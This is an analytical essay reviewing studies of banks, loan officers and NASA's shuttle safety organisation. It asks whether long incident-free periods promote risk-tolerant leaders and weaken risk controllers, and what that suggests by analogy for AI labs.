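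Li and Tong found that overconfident managers were more likely to become chief executive and more likely to lose the job afterwards. When a chief executive retired, the successor tended to have the same level of confidence. After a dismissal, boards usually chose someone Li and Tong classify as rational, and firms that had dismissed an overconfident chief executive then cut back their excessive investment. A later version of the study, *Who shall succeed?*, found that boards also prefer rational successors when a company is in recession or changing its strategy.

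This pattern fits the claim about AI labs fairly well, since boldness persists while things go smoothly and boards correct it after trouble. But the correction was weaker when the new chief executive came from inside the company. Li and Tong attribute this to chief executives picking subordinates who think like them, which leaves the board few rational managers to choose from. The model lab has the same problem when it replaces fired leaders with people from a level that is already 70% bold.

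Some evidence also supports the assumption that the people who decide on promotions see only outcomes. *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) found that firms hiring from within tend to pick the more confident candidate. Overconfident executives were more likely to become CEO where directors were busy or entrenched, which suggests that such boards mistake luck for skill.

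However, Li and Tong mention a 2013 study by Choi and colleagues, covering more countries, in which overconfident chief executives disproportionately followed other overconfident chief executives. The options measure is also ambiguous, because an executive might keep options out of a taste for risk or out of well-founded confidence in the company. In innovative industries, overconfident executives were both more common and more likely to stay until retirement, perhaps because boards there want them. If AI labs are like other innovative companies, any boldness among their leaders may be partly a deliberate choice, and that part would exist even without a long incident-free stretch.

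### People who fit in

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations become more uniform over time through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that suit them, employers hire people who seem to fit, and those who don't fit leave. ("Selection" in this theory means only the choice of whom to hire.)

Most early tests compared organisations at a single moment, which can't show whether each one is becoming more uniform. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, followed personality, but not risk tolerance, over several waves of data. They found that people within an organisation become more alike, to varying degrees, and most strongly in extraversion. Hiring contributed most to this, and attraction contributed most to the differences between organisations.

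Under Schneider's theory, a lab whose founders and first employees worry about AI should attract and keep worried people, and quiet years alone would not reverse that. The theory predicts a bolder staff only once bold people set the tone, because cautious staff then have a growing reason to leave. In the model, the yearly departure rate for cautious staff could then rise from 15% to 17%, 19% and 21% instead of staying constant. This would make the leadership 78% bold after four years instead of 75%, a small difference.

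### Getting burned

The main force in the other direction is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. People avoid whatever went badly for them, so they never find out whether they were just unlucky. Denrell and March showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) that this biases both learning and selection against risky and unfamiliar options.

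The bias appears even when people process their experience sensibly. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) gives the example of someone who tries an option worth zero on average. They try it twice, then ten more times if the first results were good on average but only once more if they were bad. A lucky first average of +1 shrinks to about 1/6 after the ten extra tries, while an unlucky −1 shrinks only to about −2/3 after the one. Across many learners, the average estimate is −0.141 and 58.7% of estimates are negative. Most learners who update their beliefs correctly also end up too pessimistic, though the average belief is unbiased.

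A lab manager who rushed one release and regretted it might avoid fast releases for years. If managers like this are common, the caution that remaining staff learn could cancel out the boldness that selection adds.

But the hot stove effect only makes people cautious after they have had a bad outcome. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) had 42 Japanese students choose 400 times between two buttons. One always paid three points, and the other paid four points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise. The students had to learn the payoffs by clicking. Fear of getting nothing pushed them towards the safe button, while the tendency to overlook rare events pushed them towards the risky one. They chose the risky button 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment, and Fujikawa concluded that the two tendencies roughly cancelled out.

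In that experiment, the "rare" bad outcome came up on one click in five. A bad outcome with a 1% chance each year probably won't happen within four years. In a quiet stretch, the hot stove effect will mostly apply to frequent, minor failures such as outages and embarrassing answers. It could even lead people to avoid caution. If a lab delays a release for extra tests and a rival takes its customers, the loss is immediate and visible, and managers may remember it the next time someone asks for a delay.

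Career penalties for visible failure matter, but they have the same limits. An organisation that mainly removes its worst performers selects differently from one that mainly promotes its best. In the contest with ten bold and ten cautious candidates, the person in last place, like the winner, is almost always bold, so firing whoever comes last would make the staff more cautious. A lab that both promotes its best performers and fires its worst could end up with bolder leaders and more careful junior staff. But people who are bold only about rare dangers seldom come last in a quiet year, so they usually face the penalty only after the shock, when they may already be running the lab.

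### When a lab doubles every year

The model has no new hires, but frontier labs have grown quickly. Suppose a lab with 100 people, half of them bold, doubles its staff every year for three years. It then has 800 employees. At the departure rates used above, about 67 of the original 100 remain, or 8% of the total.

Hiring therefore largely determines what share of the whole workforce is bold. If 60% of the newcomers are bold, and departures among them don't change that share, about 60% of the lab is bold too. Cautious members of the original staff left faster than bold ones, but this changes the lab's total by less than half a percentage point. Anyone who measured only the average attitude of employees would conclude that selection after hiring hardly matters.

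The effect on leadership is different. Suppose the lab has 40 senior posts and gives 30 of them to original staff because they know its systems best. About 21 of those 30 would be bold with the promotion bias in the model, compared with about 15 without it. The six additional bold leaders would hold 15% of all senior posts, and senior staff approve releases and decide on the next promotions.

Growth also makes the model's schedule more plausible. Few people rise four levels in four years at a company of constant size, but a company that doubles every year constantly opens new management posts, and someone who joined as a junior researcher might run a department three years later. Faster growth therefore allows more rounds of promotion within a quiet stretch of a given length.

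A fast-growing lab can also hire leaders from outside, but they were promoted elsewhere, perhaps at companies with the same bias. Founders are an exception, because they did not have to win a promotion to get their positions. If a cautious founder keeps the final say over releases, the lab may stay careful even when three quarters of its leaders are bold.

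## Do banks promote risk-takers in good times and punish them after losses?

Banks promote bankers who lend more, and corporate bankers whose loans go bad are more likely to leave and to end up in a worse job. But nobody seems to have compared promotions in booms with promotions in busts, which a direct test would require. Each existing study covers one part of the question, such as promotion, punishment, pay or memory. All of them are about banks, so they bear on AI labs only by analogy.

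### The careers of corporate bankers

*Credit and Punishment* (Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli, 2017) followed 1,436 bankers who arranged loans to large companies between 1994 and 2014. American companies publish their most important loan contracts, which the responsible bankers sign. Gao and colleagues matched the names on the signature pages to profiles on a professional networking site, then checked which borrowers later defaulted, went bankrupt or had their credit ratings cut.

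A one-standard-deviation increase in a banker's lending over the previous three years (roughly the difference between an average banker and a busy one) raised the chance of an internal promotion by about 3.5 percentage points, from a usual 8%.

In a typical year 5.5% of bankers left their bank, and trouble at one of a banker's borrowers in that year or the year before raised the chance of leaving by 2.4 percentage points. A rating cut raised it by 2.1 points, and a default or bankruptcy by 6.4. The effect was larger for bankers whose bank had led the loan than for those whose bank had only taken a share of it.

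Some bankers may have left by choice, so Gao and colleagues looked at where they went. Bankers who left after trouble were 6 to 8 percentage points more likely than other leavers to move to a lower title or a less prestigious bank, which people rarely choose to do. They also compared 205 bankers who had trouble to 500 trouble-free bankers who had shared a loan with them, assuming that people who work on the same loans have a similar appetite for risk. The bankers with trouble were still 3.6 to 7.7 percentage points more likely to leave.

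The reward looks much larger than the punishment. About 10% of bankers had a troubled borrower in any two-year window. If lending a lot more doubled this to 20%, the yearly chance of leaving would rise by 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24 percentage points, while the chance of promotion would rise by 3.5 points. Losing a job is worse than missing a promotion, but the extra promotion would be about fifteen times as likely as the extra departure.

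In the promotion model above, bold candidates were 1.25 times as likely to move up in each round. Busy bankers are about 1.44 times as likely as average ones to be promoted each year (11.5% against 8%), but promotions are infrequent. At those rates, 39% of busy bankers and 28% of average ones would win at least one promotion in four years, so the advantage has little time to compound. It can compound more at a lab that doubles in size every year.

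The study shows that banks reward bankers who lend a lot, and taking risks helps bankers do that. But some lend a lot because they are good at finding sound borrowers, and the study doesn't show whether risky lenders are promoted faster than careful ones who lend the same amount.

It also does not split promotions by boom and bust. The same data could probably show whether the reward for lending grows with the years since the last bust and shrinks after the next one. The results on departures give a partial answer. Bad loans had about the same effect on departures when 2008 to 2010 were excluded, and the share of bankers who left did not rise in 2008. Banks therefore seem to punish individual bad loans in ordinary years instead of waiting for a crash.

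Steady punishment counts against the claim about labs, because it removes some careless people before they reach the top. But it works less well on people who have already risen. Vice presidents were significantly more likely to leave after trouble, while the effect for directors, who rank higher, was weaker and statistically insignificant. Bankers with less than ten years at their bank were about 3 percentage points more likely to leave, while those with more than ten were almost no more likely to leave than usual. A banker whose bad loans take a decade to surface may therefore go unpunished.

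The bankers who stayed also wrote stricter contracts after trouble with a borrower, and there was some sign that their colleagues did too. This learning happened alongside any selection.

Selection can only matter if people differ in lasting ways. Gao, Martin and Pacelli (2017), in *Do Loan Officers Impact Lending Decisions?*, tested this with 7,892 loan officers, 17% of whom moved between banks. If an officer's loans stay similar after a move, the cause is probably the officer rather than the bank. Lasting differences between officers accounted for 47% of the variation in later defaults, over 13 times as much as differences between banks. This method can exaggerate the role of individuals when so few people move, but among the movers alone, officers still explained at least two to three times as much as banks. Loan officers therefore seem to keep a lending style when they change banks, though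 that style could reflect skill as much as risk tolerance.

### Outside options and the threat of dismissal

Kecht and Schneider (2026), in *Bankers' Outside Options and Financial Risk*, argue that bankers take more risk when other banks are hiring, because people fear dismissal less when they can easily find another job.

In their model a banker can save effort, or earn a bonus, by screening borrowers less carefully. Some of the extra loans fail later, and the bank may then dismiss the banker. But a banker who has already moved to a better job escapes. The deterrent effect of dismissal is proportional to

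(1 − λμ/η)²

λ is the chance that another employer makes an offer before the loan fails, and μ is the chance that the bank declines to match an offer the banker prefers. η is the number of jobs the banker has sampled so far, counting the new offer. A new offer has a one in η chance of being the best yet, so λμ/η is the chance that the banker has left by the time the loan fails. The expression is squared because a bank that finds dismissal less useful also dismisses fewer people.

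Suppose μ is 50% and a hiring boom doubles λ from 30% to 60%. For a young banker with η = 2, the chance of having left in time rises from 7.5% to 15%, and the deterrent weakens by 16%. For an older banker with η = 10, it rises from 1.5% to 3%, and the deterrent weakens by only 3%.

To test the model, Kecht and Schneider needed a measure of outside options that a bank's own lending could not distort. They used LinkedIn employment histories of senior American finance staff to count hiring at the places where each bank's former staff had gone. Suppose 60% of the people who left bank A between one and three years ago went to bank B, and 40% went to bank C. If B now hires ten senior people and C hires five, none of them from A, then A's score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. Kecht and Schneider's reasoning is that people at A hear from former colleagues that B and C are hiring.

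This shows cause and effect only if, after the statistical controls, hiring at B and C has no connection with A's lending except through the job prospects of A's bankers. A boom in risky loans could break that assumption, since B and C might hire more people and A might lend more even if nobody at A were thinking of leaving. When Kecht and Schneider controlled for lending at the connected banks, their estimates hardly changed. The effect on borrower risk also weakened where courts had made it easier to enforce non-compete agreements, which restrict moves to rivals. A general lending boom would not obviously produce that pattern, though no check can rule out every hidden common cause.

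A one-standard-deviation improvement in outside options raised growth in lending to riskier companies by 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points, a small effect equal to at most 4% of the usual variation. Banks didn't charge more for the added risk, and more of the borrowers later had their ratings cut repeatedly.

In 499 loans that Kecht and Schneider could match to the banker who signed them, a later rating cut raised the banker's chance of leaving within two years by 10.3 percentage points. When outside options were one standard deviation better, this increase was 8.2 points (80%) smaller. Over three years, it was 86% smaller.

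It is tempting to read this as banks forgiving bad loans when jobs are plentiful. But the penalty is a gap between two groups, and it can also close because bankers with good loans leave more often. The estimates for two years imply the following changes in the chance of leaving:

| | Average outside options | Better outside options |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower kept its rating | baseline | +6.0 points |
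| Borrower suffered a rating cut | +10.3 points | +8.1 points |
| Gap between the two | 10.3 points | 2.1 points |

Departures fell by 2.2 points among bankers with bad loans and rose by 6.0 among the others. The gap therefore narrowed mostly because successful bankers left more often. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% range for the 8.2-point reduction in the gap runs from about 0.6 to 15.9, so the sample supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

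Younger bankers responded most, as the model predicts. When outside options improved by one standard deviation, the chance that a 30-year-old banker's borrower would suffer a rating cut, or several, rose by 15 to 20 percentage points depending on the measure, compared with 1 to 10 points for a 45-year-old's. This finding is about how much risk bankers took, and Kecht and Schneider did not show that the penalty itself shrank more for younger bankers.

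They found a similar pattern among about 140,000 financial advisers, a sample large enough for firmer conclusions. Misconduct raised an adviser's chance of leaving the firm by 44.3 percentage points when outside options were average, and by 35.7 points when outside options had been better the year before. That is a 19% reduction, far below 80%. Among advisers who left, good outside options also roughly halved the extra difficulty of finding another job in the industry after misconduct.

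Kecht and Schneider checked whether selection explained the lending results, with better bankers leaving and worse ones staying to make the loans. Controlling for the number of people who joined and left each bank barely changed the results, which suggests that the same people took more risk because they had less to fear. This differs from the claim that incident-free stretches select lab staff for risk tolerance, though it could produce the same risky decisions.

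The study also provides limited evidence about booms because it compares banks within the same quarter, which removes any effect a boom has on all of them at once. It is reasonable to infer that bankers' discipline weakens across a whole boom, since jobs are easier to find then, but the estimates don't measure this.

### Mortgage bankers after 2008

Banks do not seem to have punished the senior bankers who packaged home loans into securities before 2008. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Do labor markets discipline?*, found that these bankers kept their jobs, won promotions and found outside jobs at rates similar to those of comparable staff elsewhere in the same banks. This was true even of those who had signed deals with high losses, high rates of misreporting or lawsuits. Their employers, meanwhile, paid record penalties, according to Goizueta Business School's *Did post-crisis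 discipline work in mortgage industry?* (2017).

Seniority may be one reason this finding differs from the punishment of corporate bankers. Griffin and colleagues studied senior people, and directors in corporate banking were also fairly safe.

The comparison groups also differ. Corporate bankers with bad loans looked unlucky or careless next to colleagues whose loans were fine. Mortgage bankers were compared with other staff at banks in crisis, so if a bank cut jobs everywhere, its mortgage bankers could have lost their jobs and still looked no worse than their peers.

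Another possible explanation is that corporate loans and mortgage securities differed in who lost money and what the losses revealed about the banker. A bank that keeps part of a corporate loan loses money when the borrower defaults, and a manager can learn something about the banker who approved the loan from a single default in a good year. Mortgage securities passed much of the risk to investors, and when house prices fell across the country, nearly everyone's deals went bad together, so a manager could learn little about one banker from that banker's losses. The evidence doesn't settle which of these explanations matters most.

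Punishment by one employer may also achieve little if another employer wants to hire the person punished. Hamdi, Kalda and Pal, in *External Punishment in Finance*, compared people who lost their jobs for misconduct with people laid off through no fault of their own. They conclude that certain finance firms prefer employees with traits associated with a record of misconduct, and pay extra for them. Their sample covers the whole finance and insurance sector, so it is not evidence about mortgage bankers in particular. The findings do suggest that risk-takers gather at the firms that want them, so that a dismissal makes the old firm more careful and the new one less careful.

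Punishing mortgage bankers would also make less sense if they had honestly misjudged the danger. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong tested whether they had by examining the personal home purchases and sales of mid-level managers in the securitisation business. Managers who expected a crash would have sold early, or at least bought cautiously, between 2004 and 2006. On average, the managers in the study did neither, and some groups bought more aggressively.

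Many insiders therefore seem to have believed in the boom. Failing to sell a home is weak evidence of confidence, since a home is also a place to live, but buying more property is stronger evidence. For AI labs, this is a reason not to assume that people who take large risks secretly know better. It also suggests that a shock could change many minds quickly.

### What happens when only the pay changes

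The cleanest way to separate incentives from selection is to keep the same people and change how they are paid. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2012) describes a large American bank that moved about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division from a fixed salary to commission in January 2005. Those officers received 80% of their old salary plus a bonus that grew with the amount they lent. Which officers moved depended on which of two old personnel databases held their records, and nobody could switch groups.

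Agarwal and Ben-David compared how lending changed between 2004 and 2005 in the commission group and in the salaried group. Anything that affected both groups, such as the state of the economy, cancels out. The data cover more than 30,000 applications and over 130 officers.

Officers on commission approved 19% more loans, and the loans were 19% larger. The loans looked safer, with better credit scores and internal ratings, but they were 28% more likely to default within a year, an increase of 1.2 percentage points. About 40% of that increase came from loans that the officers would have turned down if they had been on a fixed salary. The bank had planned to extend commission to everyone in 2006 but went back to salaries.

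Lending standards fell in less than a year among the same staff, so the decline didn't require anyone to leave or be promoted. Agarwal and Ben-David point out that officers may have read the new pay scheme as a hint from management to lend more, in which case both the hint and the pay influenced them.

Perhaps the bonus worked mainly on officers who were already inclined to take risks. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, are the best source on this, because they gave personality tests to many of the loan officers in their experiment. About 200 officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience, judged real applications from the past whose outcomes the researchers knew. Chance determined how each session paid. The three main schemes, in rupees per loan, were these:

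| Scheme | Approved, repaid | Approved, defaulted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Reward for quality | 50 | −100 | 0 |
| Reward for volume | 20 | 20 | 0 |

An officer who cares only about money should approve a loan under the baseline scheme if its chance of repayment, p, is above 50%. Under the quality scheme, p must be above two thirds for the expected payoff, 50p − 100(1 − p), to be positive. Under the volume scheme, the officer should approve every loan.

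Real officers' behavior shifted in these directions, but by less. The volume scheme raised approvals by about 8 points from a baseline of 71%. The quality scheme hardly reduced overall lending but cut approvals of bad loans by about 11 points. Many officers screened carefully even when it earned them nothing, which Cole and colleagues attribute partly to concern for their reputations and careers.

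Personality made little difference to how people responded to the schemes. Five of the 24 combinations of traits and incentives were statistically significant, more than the one or two expected by chance, but they formed no clear pattern. Optimistic or overconfident officers did not respond more strongly to bonuses than their colleagues. However, only 64 officers took the optimism test and only 69 were measured for overconfidence, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

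This counts against the idea that a bad bonus scheme is dangerous only when bold people work under it. It is still consistent with lasting differences between people, because traits affected how officers behaved under every scheme. Overconfident officers read less of each file, and risk-averse ones read more. An officer at the 75th percentile of effort read about 45% more sections than one at the 25th, a larger gap than any pay scheme produced. Replacing careful people could therefore reduce checking more than changing their pay would.

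However, risk-averse loan officers were more likely to approve loans that later failed, even though they read more. A lab that kept all its risk-averse staff would therefore not necessarily catch more of the dangerous models.

### Lenders who have never seen a bust

Banks can also become less cautious because staff who lived through the last bust retire, get promoted or forget its lessons. Berger and Udell (2002), in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, propose that loan officers learn mostly from loans that fail. Just after a bust, they know which borrowers and contracts got the bank into trouble. As years pass, more of the staff have never seen a bust, and the others' skills fade.

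The bank's internal checks weaken at the same time. Loan review, the department that audits officers' decisions, judges officers largely by how their loans turn out, so when almost no loans fail, it has trouble telling a good officer from a lucky one. Regulators and investors have the same problem judging the bank as a whole.

Berger and Udell tested this on American banks from 1980 to 2000, with more than 200,000 yearly observations. They defined each bank's last bust as the year in the past decade when it set aside the largest share of its loans for losses. Each additional year since the bust was associated with business lending growth about 0.53 percentage points higher. After five years, the difference is 2.65 points, compared with average growth of 6.5%.

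The result held even after controlling for everything that affected all banks in the same year, such as the national economy. It therefore reflects the time since a bank's own bust rather than a mood shared by the whole industry. A test on AI labs would also have to separate a lab's own history from industry-wide pressures.

But faster growth is weak evidence of worse judgement. Berger and Udell did not observe who worked at the banks or what those people remembered. They controlled for each bank's capital and profits, but a bank that has recovered from bad loans has other reasons to lend more. If banks had lowered their standards, we might also expect them to charge less for risk. Prices barely changed at large banks, which made most of the loans in the pricing data. Loans got noticeably cheaper only at smaller banks, by about 0.05 percentage points a year at the smallest.

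Recent experience affects individual lenders more directly. *Loan spreads and credit cycles* (Carvalho, Gao and Ma, 2023) compares the interest that loan officers charged on large corporate loans with house prices where the officers owned property. *Overreaction in Credit Spreads* (Gao, 2019), an earlier presentation of the work, reports that officers charged significantly less when prices near their own homes had risen faster. Greater personal wealth did not explain the difference.

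A company's ability to repay has little to do with house prices on its banker's street, so this looks like a mistake in belief. But Carvalho and colleagues found the effect only when the borrower owned real estate, and only during housing booms and busts. Experience seems to influence experts when the evidence is uncertain and the experience looks relevant. At an AI lab, the equivalent might be a researcher who has only worked with well-behaved models and has to judge a new one whose test results are ambiguous.

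Turnover can weaken a bank even if the people who leave are no more cautious than those who stay. Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025), in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, used monthly employment records from Brazil for 2003 to 2019. Banks with higher turnover had thinner reserves against risk, faster loan growth and lower profits. The effects were stronger when turnover reduced experience and when loan officers left.

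Norden and colleagues attribute this to the loss of knowledge that is useful only inside one bank, such as how a particular client behaves under pressure. Turnover can therefore do harm even if nobody favours risk-takers. A lab that lost the people who know its monitoring systems would be in a similar position, whatever their attitude to risk.

### What carries over to AI labs

The finding most likely to apply to AI labs is the effect of rewarding output whose harm appears late. Small-business lending and AI research have little in common, but in both a manager can see this quarter's output but not yet the damage. The commission experiment suggests that if a lab began to tie bonuses closely to release dates, its standards could slip within a year with the same staff, while its paperwork might improve. The evidence that banks select for risk tolerance is thin by comparison, because it rests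 on promotions for lending volume.

Discipline probably carries over less well. Even in good years a bank sees some borrowers get into trouble, so it can find and remove some careless lenders before a crash. A lab's minor failures reveal less about who is careless with rare dangers. A loan contract also carries a signature, while hundreds of people may contribute to a model and no single one of them is clearly to blame. (Banks have separate staff to check risk, as well as tools such as deferred pay and job rotation, and labs could copy these.)

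Labs also differ from corporate lenders in who bears the losses. A bank loses money when a corporate loan it made fails, but much of the harm from an AI system would fall on people outside the lab. In that respect, a lab is more like the banks that sold mortgage securities. If several labs had similar failures at once, their leaders might also escape blame, as the mortgage bankers did. It would be easier to blame a lab's leaders if it failed while its rivals did not.

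Many frontier researchers have good outside job options, since rival labs compete for them, and many are young. The banking evidence suggests that the threat of dismissal should do little to restrain them. But these options also protect cautious people. A safety researcher who can get another job within weeks can more safely object to a release, and can resign if the objection fails. The banking studies offer little evidence on whether a cautious person would object or resign, because bankers could gain from taking more risk.

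## Do the people who check risk lose standing when nothing goes wrong?

They sometimes do. NASA's safety staff lost authority during successful years before both space shuttle disasters, but risk officers at large American banks gained rank and pay in the years before the 2008 crisis. This matters for AI labs because people who check risk can keep their jobs but lose the power to stop a release. The evidence comes from banks, spaceflight, drug companies and other industries with dangerous technology, so it applies to labs only by analogy.

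### Why good years favour the loan officer

According to Guttentag and Herring, when a bank's lending is growing and profitable, the officers who make the loans gain influence over policy, and the staff officers who limit the bank's exposure to shocks lose influence correspondingly.

The cause is partly accounting. Profit-and-loss statements cover short periods and show a loan officer's work as income. A staff officer mostly works to prevent losses, and prevented losses don't appear anywhere.

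Suppose a risk officer costs a bank $1 million a year and blocks loans that would have earned $4 million a year. The loans would also have had a 2% chance each year of losing $400 million, an average loss of $8 million a year. The officer saves the bank 8 − 4 − 1 = $3 million a year on average. But in any year when the $400 million loss would not have happened, the officer seems to cost the bank $5 million. The chance of ten such years in a row is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, and the apparent cost over those years is $50 million.

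The bank could correct this by setting aside $8 million a year against the loans. The loans would then show a yearly loss of $4 million instead of a profit, and the officer who blocked them would look sensible. Guttentag and Herring say banks usually didn't do this. Their reserves covered losses that had already happened, were about to happen or came regularly, as with consumer loans. Tax laws also discouraged reserves against rare events.

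In the 1970s, loss rates supported the loan officers against anyone who wanted to slow foreign lending. Citibank's losses from 1971 to 1980 averaged 0.29% of its foreign loans and 0.70% of its domestic ones, so foreign lending looked safer. After the debt crisis began in 1982, eight of the ten largest American banks disclosed that they had lent more than their equity to five countries that were having trouble repaying.

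Guttentag and Herring add that loan officers could not have dominated policy without support from senior management, which believed the bank could stop lending in time. Their account of how banks worked is plausible, but they don't measure anyone's influence. Testing it requires a way to observe how much power risk officers have.

### Rank and pay before the 2008 crisis

Outsiders can't see who wins arguments inside a bank, but listed companies publish who their executives are and what the best-paid ones earn. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used such records to build an index for 72 American bank holding companies, which are groups that own banks. These companies held 78% of the assets of the American banking system at the end of 2007. The index combines six facts about each company in each year from 1994 to 2009:

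- whether it had a chief risk officer, or an equivalent, responsible for the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

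Ellul and Yerramilli compared the index with several measures of performance, including tail risk, which they define as the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Across their sample, tail risk was 4.7%.

Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the size of these effects, because they come from comparing different companies. A cautious bank may both appoint powerful risk officers and avoid dangerous loans, without the first causing the second.

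Ellul and Yerramilli also followed the same companies from 1995 to 2010 to reduce that problem. When a company's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was 13.2% lower. For an average company, that would reduce the fall on its worst days from 4.7% to about 4.1%. Bank managers who have had a scare might strengthen controls and cut risks at the same time, which would produce the same pattern. Further tests suggested that this could not explain the whole effect, though Ellul and Yerramilli concede that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

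So strong risk controllers probably help in a crisis, but these banks did not weaken them during the good years. In 1994, 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did. The share of banks whose chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives rose from 11% in 1994 to 44% in 2009, and the average index rose from 0.479 to 0.729.

That is a serious problem for the claim. The largest yearly increase came in 2000, shortly after Russia's financial crisis of 1998 and a 1999 law that let American banks enter new businesses, so a recent scare may have contributed to it. But if risk officers lose standing in calm periods, the index should have fallen again before 2007, and instead it rose gradually.

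A defender of the claim could reply that a senior title doesn't necessarily give a risk officer power. Ellul and Yerramilli consider that banks might appoint risk managers to please supervisors and leave the real decisions to traders and executives. Companies with a higher index did better, which counts against this as a complete explanation. But titles can lose value as they become common. If every bank promotes its risk officer, the index can still separate careful banks from careless ones, even though a given score means less than it did ten years earlier. Banks' exposure was also growing, so better-paid risk officers might still have been weaker relative to the risks they had to control.

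Ellul and Yerramilli's results on share prices partly support Guttentag and Herring. Companies with stronger risk management had higher share returns in 2007 and 2008 but not in other years, so shareholders gave executives little reason to value risk management in quiet times. But these companies also earned more on their assets over the whole period, and the link was stronger during the crisis. If the link holds even in quiet years, a risk officer doesn't always look like a pure cost in the accounts.

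The banks hit hardest in 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks in the following years. They did not improve significantly faster or slower than the others from 1998 to 2000, from 2000 to 2003, or from 2003 to 2006. If a scare strengthened risk controllers and calm then weakened them, these banks should have tightened their controls most and then relaxed them. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly rigid. They cite Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), who found that the financial institutions that did worst in 1998 were also among the worst performers in 2007 and 2008.

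If AI labs are like this, which lab has an accident may matter more than how long the industry has gone without one. A lab with weak risk controllers in its first year might still have weak ones in its tenth, whatever happened in between.

### HBOS and its head of risk

HBOS, a large British bank, sought emergency funding from the Bank of England on 1 October 2008. *The failure of HBOS plc (HBOS)* (2015), a report by Britain's financial regulators, the FCA and PRA, concluded that a shortage of cash directly triggered the failure but largely reflected deeper worries about whether the bank was solvent.

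Comsure's *UK regulators report on the failure of HBOS Group*, a consultancy's summary of the regulators' findings, describes executives who pursued rapid and uncontrolled growth "unchallenged by the board or by control functions", and a board that lacked banking experience. These findings are consistent with risk controllers having little influence, but they don't show that the controllers lost influence during the good years.

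HBOS dismissed Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, years before the bank collapsed. This is the best-known evidence that HBOS drove out a cautious person. Moore attributes the dismissal to his warnings about the bank's growth, but HBOS disputed that. Moore (2015), in *HBOS collapse*, treated the official report as a vindication and wanted action against every director and senior manager involved, not just ten of them.

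The report supports the view that HBOS grew dangerously fast. But a bank can have an unrelated reason for dismissing someone who was right about the danger. One dismissal also can't show whether HBOS's risk staff left more often as the boom went on. Whatever the reason for it, the dismissal may still have discouraged colleagues from raising concerns, because they could see what had happened to someone who did.

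### Safety staff before Challenger

Investigators had much better access to NASA. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) examined why the shuttle broke apart during launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. After many hours of testimony, the commission noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference held the evening before the launch to discuss it, and none sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

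The Commission describes a decline from the Moon landings, when safety staff had been far more prominent. NASA declared the shuttle operational after its first four flights, which were tests. Several safety offices then lost staff or were reorganised, apparently because managers thought that "routine" flights needed less checking. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the booster rockets, the safety workforce (safety capacity, in the terms used for AI labs) shrank while the number of flights (exposure) grew.

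NASA's organisation made matters worse. At Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center, safety offices reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. At headquarters, the chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety and a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's safety, reliability and quality, and another spent 10%, which adds up to about a third of one full-time job.

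These losses had practical effects. Challenger broke apart because hot gas escaped past a rubber O-ring seal in a joint of one booster. Inspectors had found only one problem with these seals in the first nine shuttle flights, but more than half of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's final flight, had one. Nobody analysed the trend, although doing so was a standard part of the safety staff's work. Wiley Bunn, who ran reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, told the Commission that when the data is assembled properly, it "just jumps off the page at you."

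The case partly fits the claim, because success made risk controllers seem less necessary and they then lost staff and authority. But NASA called the shuttle operational after only four test flights, not after years without incident, and it had planned some of the reduction from the start. In 1974 it created a crew safety panel that was meant to work only until the test flights ended. The panel met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 and effectively stopped meeting in 1980, before the shuttle had flown. A lab could similarly treat safety work as something needed only to launch its first models, whatever its accident record.

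Safety staff gave up some of this power willingly. In 1983, NASA stopped requiring its centres to report flight safety problems and trends to the shuttle programme's managers. Martin Raines, the director of safety, reliability and quality assurance at the Johnson Space Center, submitted that change. He later explained that the old requirements had not been productive for the operational phase. This looks like a risk controller learning to worry less, rather than being selected against for too much caution.

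### From Challenger to Columbia

NASA reformed its safety organisation after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but it lost Columbia and its crew in February 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that safety staff had again been silent, though it had expected a vigorous safety organisation unlike the one before Challenger. It also found that, over 22 years of flights, managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance issue.

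This was partly because the reform was incomplete. The Rogers Commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority across NASA and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA created the office without that authority. In 1990, the government's auditors found that safety offices at NASA's centres still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. NASA had not changed this by 2003.

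The reaction against safety work also came quickly. The shuttle returned to flight in September 1988. According to *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), a part of the Board's report, NASA announced in early 1991, after less than three years of successful flights, that it wanted to cut the shuttle's budget by 3% to 5% a year. It was responding to a perception that it had overreacted to Challenger and that layers of inspection had created a "bloated and costly safety program".

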